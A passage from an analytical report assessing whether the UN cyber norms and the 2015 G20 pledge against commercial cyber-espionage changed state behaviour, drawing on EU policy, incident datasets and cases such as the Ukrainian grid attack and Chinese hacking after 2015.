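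Norm j is about reporting vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a product that an attacker could exploit. A disclosure policy tells people who find a vulnerability how to report it safely. In 2022, seven years after the norm, the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, found that Belgium, France, Lithuania and the Netherlands were the only member states with such a policy in effect. The Dutch government had published its guidance in January 2013, before the norm existed. The big change in rules came in December 2022, when the EU adopted NIS2, a binding law that requires every member state to have a disclosure policy and to name a response team as a trusted intermediary between the finder and the manufacturer.

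The text of NIS2 gives little sign that its drafters worked from the UN norm. The directive uses "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", a term common among security engineers, rather than norm j's "responsible reporting". Its recitals refer to two technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization for guidance on the subject. They justify the directive mainly on the grounds that differences between national rules were hampering the EU's internal market. The drafters almost certainly knew of the UN framework, because the European Commission published its proposal on the same day in December 2020 as a cyber security strategy that promoted responsible state behaviour abroad. They seem to have regarded the norms as a matter for diplomats. Internal drafts or interviews could still reveal an influence that the published text does not show.

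EU foreign policy documents, by contrast, often refer to the UN framework. In 2018 the member states declared that governments should not use proxies to commit wrongful acts with ICTs, in almost the same words as the 2015 report. Many of the EU's public statements on attacks against other countries also cite the framework. The most likely example of the forum affecting the EU's own procedures is a set of 2023 guidelines on how member states should respond to cyber operations. The guidelines list nine considerations for governments deciding whether to name the state behind an attack, including whether naming it would advance responsible state behaviour, which covers respect for voluntary norms. This is a change in procedure that refers to the norms, but it isn't clear from the guidelines how much weight ministers give them against, say, the risk of escalation.

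Pawlak and Rupp offer two readings. The UN effect may be limited, because the EU adopted many measures for its own reasons, or the norms may be so deeply embedded that officials follow them without mentioning them. The second reading resembles internalisation, the last stage in Finnemore and Sikkink's model. But officials normally argue about a norm before they take it for granted, so if this had happened here, the proposals and debates after 2015 should contain traces of that argument. The second reading also treats silence as evidence of deep influence, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against it. The dates and text of NIS2 fit the first reading better.

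The EU also pays for cyber security projects in other countries. One supported Malaysia's cyber security agency while the country prepared its Cyber Security Act of 2024. Others help governments in eastern Europe align their rules with NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive. Countries that hope to join the EU have good reason to follow it whatever the UN recommends. In 2022 the member states said that this aid should be better connected to the UN norms.

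### How much other governments have reported

Outside the EU's institutions, few governments have published a systematic account of what they did to implement the norms. Pawlak and Rupp name five: Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Russia's paper uses a different list of norms. Twelve EU members have published a joint paper on norm c alone, but none has published an account covering all eleven. UNIDIR runs a survey in which states can assess their own implementation, and Czechia is the only UN member that has published its answers.

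The five papers appeared between 2019 and 2021, while the first OEWG and the sixth GGE were meeting, and Britain submitted its paper to the OEWG. The talks therefore probably prompted governments to write the papers, but not necessarily to adopt the measures they describe. Britain, for example, cited Cyber Europe, an exercise series that had been running since 2010, to show how it was implementing norm g.

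More states have said how they think international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, puts the number at 37, about a fifth of UN members. The African Union and the EU have also each adopted a common position. These statements can be useful later, because other governments can quote a state's legal position back to it, but they do not require a ministry to do anything differently.

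These low numbers count only what governments have reported, and a government may have built a good deal without writing it up for the UN. The EU was in that position until recently. In July 2026 its diplomatic service, the EEAS, announced that the EU had given other states an initial overview of how it implements the norms, organised around the 2021 GGE's guidance. The overview describes laws, policies and structures that the EU already had.

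The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) went further in February 2025, when it published a checklist of steps its members could take to carry out the norms and the training or other support they might need. The checklist is explicitly about the UN norms, which makes it one of the clearest cases of another body taking up the UN text. The African Union began work on its own guidelines in 2026. These are instructions for implementation, and only evidence from individual member states would show that anyone had followed them.

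The UN process has also produced confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to reassure one another and avoid misunderstandings. The most concrete is a global directory of contact points, which opened in 2024 and lists officials whom other governments can contact during an incident. The directory would not exist without the forum, but the number of states that have joined does not measure how much they use it. Better evidence of its effect would be how many messages governments sent through it during real incidents, how quickly they received answers, and whether they would otherwise have used another channel.

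RUSI doubts that such measures do much for peace. During the Cold War, rival blocs gave each other advance notice of military exercises and accepted limits on where they could station forces. Cyber operations depend on secrecy and surprise, so advance notice makes little sense, and most of the states exchanging information are not potential enemies. In a statement to the July 2026 plenary, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, linked one of the UN measures to regular seminars, workshops and training programmes. These may help officials know whom to call, but they provide far less reassurance than arms control once did.

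### Why states could not agree on a checklist

Gafoor wanted the second OEWG to adopt a voluntary checklist of practical actions for carrying out the norms. UNIDIR (2026) counts it among the specific proposals that moved states beyond reaffirming earlier reports. RUSI describes the checklist's requirements as minimal, such as acknowledging receipt of a message. The checklist had broad support, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, but the OEWG left it for further discussion instead of adopting it.

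States disagreed about what to do next. Russia, Iran and Cuba argued that the UN had "overemphasized" implementation and should keep developing new rules, including binding ones, as technology changed. Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that follows internet policy, reports that Russia, Iran and their allies used the OEWG to press for a new treaty. Part of their case has some merit. RUSI, which harshly criticizes some of Russia's other proposals, agrees that the 2015 norms do not address later developments such as cloud computing and AI, and calls the lack of accountability the chief problem with cyber norms. States that wanted a treaty also had reason to be wary of a checklist, since it would have strengthened the voluntary framework they considered inadequate.

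Western governments replied that existing international law was sufficient and that states should carry out what they had already agreed before negotiating more. They proposed leaving any decision on new norms to the permanent forum. The argument for implementation first was strong because so few governments could show what they had done about the first eleven norms. Several developing countries supported it but pointed out that they lacked the money and staff to do the work. It also suited countries that had opposed a binding treaty since 1998, because it left less time to negotiate one.

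States could pursue both in parallel, as the OEWG's final report said. But the group worked by consensus, so any government could block the text, and each side could withhold what the other wanted. The Stimson Center, an American think tank that had long recommended tools of this kind, believes the checklist was probably part of a compromise over the wording on new norms. The supporters of new norms did not get much either. The final report softened the language on additional norms, and states adopted neither of the two that delegations had proposed, on access to information technology and on countermeasures. In *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, Bean welcomed the consensus but judged that the agreement fell short on tangible implementation.

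A shared checklist would have fixed in advance what counted as implementation and made it harder for ministries to pick whichever existing programmes looked best, though it would not have shown why a government acted. Pawlak and Rupp still based part of their questions about the EU on the draft.

The dispute continued in the Global Mechanism, whose mandate covers ways to implement the existing norms and recognises that states could develop additional ones over time. Because of this disagreement, states could not settle the agenda for the July plenary at the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, and they adopted one only on the day the plenary opened.

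## The UN cyber norms: whether states held back in their operations

Norm f, which protects critical infrastructure, is the prohibitive norm that researchers can most easily compare with events. Under it, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in serving the public. If the norm changed conduct, states should have attacked power grids and water systems less often or less severely after 2015 than they would have without it. Several research groups count such attacks, but only those that somebody discovered and made public.

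### What the incident counts show

The Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset covers operations between rival states from 2000 to 2020. *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, a Modern War Institute summary of version 2.0, counts 433 incidents. Spying made up 61% of them and simple disruption 28%, while 10.7% did more serious damage to the target's systems. The dataset rates severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death), and no incident scored above six.

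In *The Dynamics of Restraint*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Herrmann (2023) used the same dataset to compare the years up to 2011 with the years after. A score of five means damage from which the victim's network could recover, and a score of six means widespread destruction.

| Incidents between rival states | 2000–2011 | 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 107 | 324 |
| All incidents per year | 9 | 36 |
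| Incidents of severity five or six | 4 | 19 |
| Severe incidents per year | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Severe incidents as a share of all | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Severe incidents became about six times as frequent. More than half of that increase reflects growth in recorded operations of every kind, since the share of operations that were severe rose much less. The numbers are also small enough for coding decisions to affect them. Stuxnet, for example, appears twice, once for the United States and once for Israel.

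Herrmann's dividing line falls three years before the norm, but the thesis names the severe incidents. At least seven of the nineteen after that line also happened after the 2015 report: two blackouts in Ukraine, the NotPetya and Bad Rabbit malware, and three data-wiping attacks that the dataset lists as Iranian operations against Saudi Arabia.

For more recent years, the main source is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University that covers criminals and politically motivated hackers as well as states. *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) uses its data to compare 2025 with 2024. Operations against targets in the EU fell from 211 to 179, and incidents in critical infrastructure sectors fell from 115 to 87. Average intensity, EuRepoC's measure of severity, fell from 2.8 to 2.6.

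This does not show that states followed the norm, because it includes attacks by criminals. The share of Russian operations with a disruptive element rose from 55% to over 69% in the same year. Waterfall Security Solutions' *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (2026) reports a similar split between states and criminals worldwide. Incidents with physical effects on industry and infrastructure fell from 76 to 57, mostly because ransomware declined, while attacks by states and politically motivated hackers doubled. Waterfall sells protection for industrial systems and has a reason to stress the threat from states, but EuRepoC's figures show the same pattern.

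### What distorts the comparison

Secrecy hides some countries' operations more than others'. The Dyadic dataset has 82 incidents between the United States and either Russia or China from 2012 to 2020, and it lists the United States as the initiator of only seven. Herrmann concludes that this count cannot be right, since US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of constant engagement with its adversaries in 2018. Russia and China rarely admit that an attack on them succeeded. The data therefore cannot show whether the Western governments that promote the norms follow them.

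Attribution, or identifying who carried out an operation, often takes years or never happens. In May 2025, the EU responded to a breach of the Czech foreign ministry that dated from 2022. Bund, Zettl-Schabath and Müller (2024), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing*, found that 58% of the incidents EuRepoC added in May 2024 had no attribution. A fall in recorded state operations in the latest year may only mean that investigators have not finished their work.

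EuRepoC also changed its inclusion rules for critical infrastructure, which norm f protects. According to its *Methodology*, an incident once needed a political dimension to qualify, such as a government victim or a state behind it. Since February 2023, researchers have also included every publicly reported incident against critical infrastructure, whoever was responsible. The dataset contained 1,643 incidents covering 23 years in April 2023 (EuRepoC, 2023) and 2,889 about a year later (EuRepoC, *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents V.1.2*, 2024). EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2023) attributed the rise in monthly figures primarily to the new rules. Comparing attacks on infrastructure before 2015 with those after 2023 would therefore show a surge even if no state had changed its behaviour. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 avoids this problem, but it starts nine years after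 the norm was agreed.

Real growth in attacks can also have causes unrelated to states' attitudes. The *Significant Multi-Domain Incidents against Critical Infrastructure (SMICI) Dataset* (2023) from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, also shows a steep rise between 2016 and 2020. It mentions easier access to hacking tools, a growing criminal market, old industrial equipment that operators had connected to the internet, and better reporting. These factors could hide some restraint by states, so the rise does not prove that the norm failed.

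### Four operations and the wording of the norm

Individual cases are more informative, but judging them depends on what the norm covers. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) argues that the norm is too vague to apply. Each UN member decides for itself what counts as critical infrastructure, and many do not publish their lists. German law, for example, designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure for cyber security. On a literal reading of the norm, an attacker who disabled a smaller German hospital might not breach it even if patients died.

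There is little doubt that the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid breached the norm against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure in violation of international law. On 23 December, the same day the General Assembly called on states to be guided by the norms, hackers took remote control of grid equipment and cut off about 225,000 customers. Bendiek and colleagues identify them as Sandworm, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. A power grid is clearly critical infrastructure, and the hackers disrupted the service deliberately. Broeders, de Busser and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting past cyber operations in light of new cyber norms*, observe that in 2020 governments condemned the defacement of Georgian websites as a violation of sovereignty, and could hardly deny that an attack on a power grid is one too. Russia's best defence would be that the norm applies in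 peacetime and the two countries were already in conflict, but the laws of war also protect civilian power supplies in most circumstances.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed data while posing as ransomware. It spread by itself through hundreds of Ukrainian organisations and then around the world, causing more than $10 billion in losses. The damage was plainly intentional in Ukraine but may not have been elsewhere. Because norm f covers only intentional damage, a state that releases malware it cannot control can argue that the norm does not cover most of the harm.

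The Viasat attack in February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, disabled modems on the KA-SAT satellite network, which served the Ukrainian military and civilian customers in several countries. Norm f covers only activity that is already illegal, so whether the attack broke it depends on the laws of war. Bund and colleagues report that Germany and the International Committee of the Red Cross accept military operations against civilian systems only if the enemy used those systems directly for military purposes. Russia could claim that exception for Ukraine, but it is harder to apply to customers in EU countries that were not at war.

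Ukraine has also attacked civilian networks. In May 2024 its military intelligence service interrupted telecommunications in Tatarstan, a Russian republic with several important arms manufacturers. The service usually announces its attacks on Russian government bodies in press statements, but it let anonymous sources claim this one. Bund and colleagues suggest that it may have done so because the target was civilian. If so, legal and normative concerns made Ukraine less willing to claim the operation openly but did not stop it.

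The case of Volt Typhoon shows a larger gap in the norm's wording, which covers damage and impairment but not access alone. US intelligence links this group to the Chinese state. It had been entering American communications and other infrastructure networks since 2021, taking great care to stay hidden, when Microsoft and the cyber security agencies of the United States and four allies revealed its activity in May 2023. *The Attribution Dividend* (2024), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, says that technical evidence seldom reveals why an intruder wants access. Microsoft had only moderate confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure later, and Chinese officials called the accusations a disinformation campaign.

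The United States may have its own reasons to tolerate this gap. Interface's examples of irresponsible operations include malware placed in Russia's power grid for possible use in a dispute over election interference. Herrmann's list of severe incidents includes an American operation against Russia called "Grid Warning". If both countries want access to each other's infrastructure in case of war, neither has much reason to support a norm that forbids it.

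### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam and let water out for hours before anyone noticed. The United States and its partners later said that the group responsible, Z-Pentest, had split from another group with links to the GRU because its members were unhappy with the GRU's funding. Under the norm, states should not "knowingly" support such attacks, but it is unclear how much state support Z-Pentest was still receiving.

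The norm applies more clearly to the attack on Poland's power grid on 29 December 2025. The hackers struck many renewable energy sites at once and tried to install DynoWiper, a program that destroys data, but failed to cause widespread disruption. Bendiek and colleagues blamed Sandworm. In July 2026, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026), Britain and the EU instead named Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Both attributions implicate the Russian state. The argument that the norm covers only peacetime might excuse the Ukrainian case, but it doesn't apply here because Poland was not at war with Russia. The UN's endorsements of the norm over ten years did not prevent the attempt.

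Other campaigns continued through 2026. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes a years-long intrusion that reached the US Department of Energy and power companies through hijacked internet-connected devices. *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December, hackers with ties to Iran were attacking the industrial control systems of water and energy suppliers in the United States and Britain, and had moved from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to targeting several manufacturers' equipment.

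### Whether clearer wording would help

Interface proposes supplementing the norms with seven "red flags", including causing injury or physical destruction, preparing to disrupt civilian infrastructure, and losing control of an operation. An affected state would respond firmly to any of them, whether or not its own law listed the target as critical. The proposal draws on 34 interviews and a survey with 29 respondents, mostly about what practitioners consider irresponsible. It would cover Volt Typhoon's access as well as the uncontrolled spread of malware like NotPetya.

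The norm covers the attacks on the Ukrainian and Polish grids on almost any reading, so vagueness cannot be the main reason it failed to restrain Russia. The attackers would have learned nothing new from more precise wording. A ban on preparing for disruption would also require someone to judge an intruder's purpose, which Interface concedes is often impossible. The main benefit of precise wording would probably be to make it harder for the victim's allies to avoid taking a position.

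Norm c, on wrongful acts launched from a state's territory, has a similar difficulty. Bendiek and colleagues describe Russia as a safe haven for cybercriminals. In 2021, the Russian group DarkSide encrypted the billing system of the American company Colonial Pipeline, and the company's precautionary shutdown led to fuel shortages on the East Coast. If Russian officials knew about the group and left it alone, they did something close to what the norm's drafters wanted to prevent. But the norm refers to "internationally wrongful acts", a legal term that usually means acts by states, so a government can argue that it doesn't cover ordinary extortion.

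### Why destructive attacks stayed rare

Defenders of the norms can still point out that the worst attacks have not happened. START's researchers found 524 disruptive incidents against infrastructure between 1992 and mid-2021, and could identify only 23 that caused physical damage. Interface knows of no operation with a direct, public link to injury or death.

Severe attacks were already rare between 2000 and 2011, before states agreed on the norms, which is evidence against the norms as the explanation. The choice of targets is also evidence against it, because governments willing to do serious damage did not avoid the systems that norm f most obviously protects. Energy was the most common sector among the 23 severe incidents in Herrmann's lists, and it accounted for 36% of the infrastructure incidents that START could trace to states.

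Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who helped create the Dyadic dataset, argued in 2014 that states hold back mainly because they fear retaliation and collateral damage. Herrmann doubts this because severe attacks have brought little retaliation. After Iranian malware wiped three-quarters of the computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, Saudi Arabia did little more than name Iran and call for better defences. This objection is weaker than it looks, because fear of retaliation would mainly prevent attacks worse than any on record, and a mild response to an attack of severity six is weak evidence of how a government would respond to one of severity nine.

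Another plausible reason is that malware has limited military value. Malware that can control industrial equipment takes rare skill to build, and SWP counted only nine publicly known cases by 2024. Russia has done far more damage to Ukrainian infrastructure with physical attacks. Because it has bombed power stations, its sparing use of malware against them probably has more to do with what malware can achieve than with a belief that they are off limits.

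Many states also get more from spying than from destruction, and disabling a rival's computers would cut off their access to its files. Herrmann found no severe Chinese operation in the dataset, despite China's technical ability, and argues that stealing information suits its aims better.

All these explanations predict few destructive attacks with or without the norms. A planning document that rejected a target because of norm f would help show how much the norms contributed, but neither Herrmann nor Bendiek and colleagues report one. According to Interface, planners rarely try to comply fully with norms, but they do weigh political consequences and the risk of retaliation.

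### Attribution and sanctions as enforcement

That last point suggests that the norms could affect operations indirectly. Planners who do not care about a norm may still care about being exposed, and a shared norm could make exposure more damaging by giving other governments a reason to join in the condemnation.

Victims accuse attackers more often than they once did. Broeders and colleagues reassessed five operations from 2010 to 2017, including Stuxnet, the Ukrainian blackout and NotPetya. They concluded that most would probably be publicly attributed if they happened today, and that governments would be more likely to call the most damaging ones breaches of law and norms. The UN talks plausibly contributed to this change in victims' conduct, but better forensic work and the war in Ukraine also made governments more able and more willing to accuse Russia.

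Punishment has been slow. The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions in July 2020, more than four years after the 2015 blackout. They covered the Russian military unit behind both the blackout and NotPetya, but the EU said they were meant to deter and did not attribute responsibility to any state. The EU has since become bolder. It blamed Russia for the Viasat attack within three months, and in June 2024 it was the first to sanction two people whom Ukraine had identified as FSB officers.

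Joint action remains rare. Bendiek and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 for a specific incident against an EU member. They found five for incidents elsewhere, and EU members joined two of those. European states issued no statement of solidarity with Norway over the dam. The joint response to the attack on Poland was stronger, but it took more than six months.

Attackers show little sign of having been deterred. SWP judged in October 2024 that political attribution had "achieved no perceptible change in behaviour" by Volt Typhoon, which was still targeting American networks more than a year after its exposure. One reason, according to EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance* for 2024, is that diplomatic tools designed to impose a single penalty are badly suited to campaigns whose gains build up over years.

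Technical measures have done more to hinder attackers. In January 2024, US authorities took down a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its activity. The group later resorted to a previously unknown software flaw, a scarce and valuable tool, which SWP takes as a sign that getting back in required more resources. The takedown did not require a UN norm, and neither did American sanctions, since the executive order authorising them dates from April 2015, before the experts finished their report. The norms therefore deter attacks only to the extent that they add to measures governments could take anyway, most likely by persuading states with no direct stake to join an accusation. Because there have been so few joint accusations, this added deterrent has probably been small compared with the value of access to a rival's power grid.

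## The G20 pledge against commercial cyber-espionage

The UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure had little visible effect on states' operations. The apparent success of the G20 leaders' 2015 pledge against stealing business secrets may have had other causes. Break-ins at Western companies by hackers based in China fell steeply between 2014 and 2016, but the fall began more than a year before the pledge, and the G20 was repeating a promise that China had already made to the United States under threat of sanctions.

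### What the pledge covers

At their November 2015 summit in Antalya, Turkey, G20 leaders affirmed that no country should use ICTs, or support their use, to steal intellectual property or confidential business data, such as trade secrets, with the intent of giving companies or industries a competitive edge (G20, 2015). Because of the condition about intent, the pledge does not cover ordinary spying. A state that hacks an aircraft manufacturer to find out how a rival's fighter jet performs does not break the pledge, but it would if it took the same files to help its own manufacturer sell airliners.

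This distinction was American, and according to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm Against Commercial*, no Chinese leader had recognised it before September 2015. President Obama maintained that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If so, the pledge required no change in American practice. If the American accusations against China were right, it would have been a deep commitment for China in Downs and colleagues' sense. Neither government said where security ends and commerce begins, which matters a great deal for technology with both military and civilian uses.

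### From the threat of sanctions to the G20 text

American officials had complained for years that China hacked Western companies and passed what it stole to Chinese ones. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), the main study of what followed, describes how the dispute became public. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant, which FireEye later bought, traced years of corporate theft to a unit of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five PLA officers, the first time it had charged foreign government personnel over commercial hacking. Obama's executive order of April 2015 allowed sanctions on foreign hackers, and by late August newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. A week before President Xi Jinping came to Washington, Obama told business leaders that these measures would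 show China that the dispute would "put significant strains on the bilateral relationship if not resolved".

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced an understanding. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of business secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold ministerial talks twice a year, where each could review how quickly the other answered requests for help with investigations. Obama said in the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that the question was "are words followed by actions?" and that sanctions remained available.

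The G20 adopted almost the same language on theft two months later. The Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* quotes Obama as saying that the United States had drafted the norms. The G20 pledge was weaker because the leaders affirmed what countries "should" do, whereas Obama and Xi had said what their own governments would do, and because it did not provide for talks, a hotline or a review.

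Burke argues that the bilateral deal between the United States and China had to come before the G20 pledge. By some estimates China was responsible for more than half of the world's state-sponsored economic espionage, so a pledge without China would have achieved little, and Washington had a better chance of persuading Beijing in one-on-one talks. Once the two largest economies agreed, the other G20 members had little reason to object.

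### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed activity from February 2013 to May 2016 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 "network compromises", meaning cases where a group got into a victim's network remotely. Of these, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries.

About 60 Chinese cyber-espionage operations were under way each month in early 2013, according to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. The number was above 70 in April 2014 and below five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). It began to fall in mid-2014 and dropped further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment, but FireEye emphasised that it had been falling for a long time by then.

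The monthly figures count all compromises that were active in a given month, not just new ones. A total of 262 over 40 months is fewer than seven new break-ins a month, so a monthly figure of 60 or 70 must consist mostly of intruders who had got in earlier. If companies learned to find and expel intruders faster after the scandals of 2013, the count would have fallen even with hackers breaking in as often as before. The figures for the last few months may also be too low, since some victims had probably not yet discovered that they had been hacked. Break-ins may therefore have fallen less than the monthly figures did.

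Hacking of companies did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used to produce them, although FireEye saw no data being taken. Another group collected files on navigation software from an American technology company. Such software is useful to both armies and businesses, and FireEye admitted that it could not classify cases like this without knowing who used the data.

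### Why the break-ins fell

The indictments of May 2014 best fit the timing of the decline, which began within weeks or months of them. FireEye thinks Beijing probably took them much more seriously than American sceptics expected. Bad publicity alone seems to have had less effect, because the count was still above 70 more than a year after Mandiant exposed the PLA unit.

The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it could explain why China agreed to the understanding and why activity dropped again before Xi's visit. FireEye's Kevin Mandia, quoted by NDTV, listed the threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result".

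Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. FireEye expected these reforms to leave fewer separate units hacking and to reduce unauthorised work on the side. The reforms fit the start of the decline about as well as the indictments do, although the largest change, a new Strategic Support Force responsible for cyber operations, came only on the last day of 2015. Burke mentions the possibility that Xi endorsed the pledge because it helped with this clean-up. If so, Washington got him to promise something he already wanted to do.

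Some hackers moved to other targets. Segal cites the Russian security company Kaspersky, which reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016. One group in FireEye's study apparently stopped targeting American organisations but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. A shift towards military secrets would be consistent with the pledge, but a shift towards the trade secrets of other countries, including G20 members India and Japan, would not.

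The remaining groups may also have become harder to detect. John Carlin, a US assistant attorney general, agreed with FireEye that the attacks had become fewer but more focused. Christopher Porter, FireEye's chief intelligence strategist, conceded that the company might have missed some, but argued in *Private Sector Cyber Intelligence Could Be Key to Workable Cyber Arms Control* (2017) that theft on the earlier scale could not have continued without any security company or victim noticing. His argument is convincing about the number of break-ins but less so about the value of what hackers took, because one well-chosen target can yield as much as many others. By 2016, a Chinese group was breaking into companies that ran other companies' IT systems, which gave it a way into their clients' systems.

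All of these figures come from the customers and equipment of one company, FireEye, and 262 cases is a small sample to divide among 40 months and 26 countries. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little to gain from announcing that there were fewer of them, but it also had a commercial reason to believe that exposing hackers works. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, wrote that American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's view that the change was part of Xi's own reforms.

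The indictments and the reforms overlap too closely for these data to separate them. The best evidence that the understanding itself mattered is an internal FireEye study, described by Porter, of hacking against companies involved in genetic research. FireEye saw a "dramatic decrease" in such hacking after September 2015, even though China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 made this technology a priority. Porter gives no figures for the decrease.

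### Accusations of renewed theft

In June 2016, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be abiding by its promise. By 2018 the US government no longer thought so. That year the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that China had supported intrusions into American companies' networks for over a decade. It later added that the theft had "increased in frequency and sophistication" since March, according to FreightWaves' *USTR*. The Trump administration was using these findings to justify tariffs on Chinese goods, so it had a reason to make the evidence look as damaging as possible. But Britain, Australia and New Zealand also publicly blamed a Chinese state-backed group for a campaign against IT providers, an accusation China denied.

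Burke offers several explanations for the relapse. China may never have intended to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have regarded it as a personal commitment to Obama that ended when Trump took office. Chinese officials may also have counted the theft of dual-use technology as national security work. The Trump administration made that argument easier by treating economic strength as a matter of national security.

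### How many cases there have been since

The most widely quoted figures come from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. Its analysts described their first results in *State-sponsored economic cyber espionage for commercial purposes on the rise*, published in The Strategist. They gave more detail in *Combatting the Threat of Cyber-Enabled IP Theft* (Priyandita, Prakash and Hogeveen, 2023), a brief for the T20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20. The newest estimate is in *State-sponsored economic cyber-espionage for commercial purposes* (Priyandita and Hogeveen, 2025), which the US State Department funded.

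| Source | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | 2014–2016 | About 40 cases |
| Priyandita and colleagues | Since 2009 | More than 300 cases |
| Priyandita and colleagues | Since 2016 | 229 cases |
| Priyandita and colleagues | Since 2020 | More than 100 cases |
| The Strategist | 2017 to 2022 | Cases tripled |
| Priyandita and colleagues | 2015 to 2022 | Cases quadrupled |
| Priyandita and Hogeveen | 2015 to 2023 | Cases quadrupled |

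The totals overlap, so adding them would count some cases more than once, but they are consistent with one another. If 229 of some 300 cases date from 2016 or later, about 70 date from the seven years before, or 10 a year. The later rate is about 33 a year, a little over three times as high. The claims that cases quadrupled are based on comparing a recent year with 2015 alone, when there were few cases.

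It is less clear what counts as a "case". The T20 brief took its totals from a public tracker of state-sponsored operations maintained by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and described them as intrusions against private entities. But The Strategist's article described the 40 cases from 2014 to 2016 as cyber-espionage operations in general, and acknowledged that not all of the later ones were likely to be economic. According to the T20 brief, only 20–30% of espionage operations since 2020 hit companies or universities. If all 100 cases since 2020 had hit such targets, the tracker would have to contain at least 330 espionage operations from about three years. The totals therefore probably include spying on governments, and perhaps 20 or 30 of those 100 cases involved a company or university.

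Even those would not all be breaches of the pledge, since states also hack companies for military secrets. The tracker includes operations by Iran and North Korea, which do not belong to the G20 and never made the pledge. Part of the increase may reflect better detection and reporting.

ASPI tried to address the problem of motive in a much smaller collection, its *Repository of Cases*, which contains 16 cases that analysts considered likely to be economic espionage. The analysts gave each case up to three points on each of four questions: whether the targets were mainly private, whether the hackers wanted commercial data, whether the group had a history of such theft, and whether the stolen data helped companies at home. The last question is the closest to what the pledge forbids, and the analysts found no concrete evidence of such help in any of the 16 cases. A case could still earn two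 of the three points on that question if the data matched the suspected state's industrial policy.

This scoring is generous. A North Korean operation against India's space agency and a nuclear plant received eight of 12 points, which counts as "high confidence", although analysts identified no firm economic objective, according to its entry. Hacking of universities that did naval research scored nine. The collection shows that states continued to hack companies after 2015, often in industries they wanted to develop, but it is not a count of proven violations.

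Estimates of the cost of espionage are no more helpful for judging the pledge. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* put the cost of all espionage against Australia at 12.5 billion Australian dollars or more in 2023–24. This was the institute's first such estimate, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. A critic writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) also complained that the study lacked a convincing method.

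### What the G20 added to the bargain

China made its promise to the United States, which had indicted Chinese officers, was preparing to sanction Chinese companies and could check progress at regular meetings. No such penalties or reviews backed the G20's endorsement. To show that the G20 itself had an effect, a researcher would need evidence either that other members gave up commercial hacking or that China refrained from hacking members with which it had no separate deal.

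No such evidence has appeared for other members. FireEye's figures for China include 80 break-ins outside the United States, but the company published a single monthly series for all countries, and that series was falling long before the Antalya summit. Australia and Canada had the G20 pledge from 2015, yet each made its own agreement with China in 2017, which suggests that neither government thought the G20 text was enough. Policing Insight reports little sign that the threat to Australia declined afterwards.

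By the American account, Chinese theft later grew worse as relations between Washington and Beijing deteriorated, even though the G20 text had not changed. If the G20's endorsement had been what restrained China, a quarrel with one member should have mattered less.

The strongest argument for the G20, made by Burke, is that a promise by twenty large economies, many of them rivals, carries more legitimacy than one between two governments or a group of allies. It gives any victim a standard to cite. But members have done little with it. Indonesia, India and Brazil all left the subject off the agenda when they chaired the G20, according to Priyandita and Hogeveen, and the T20 brief in 2023 still called for a working group to explain how members should carry out the pledge. The G20 clearly helped to spread the pledge's wording, but it probably had little effect on hacking.

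### Private companies as monitors

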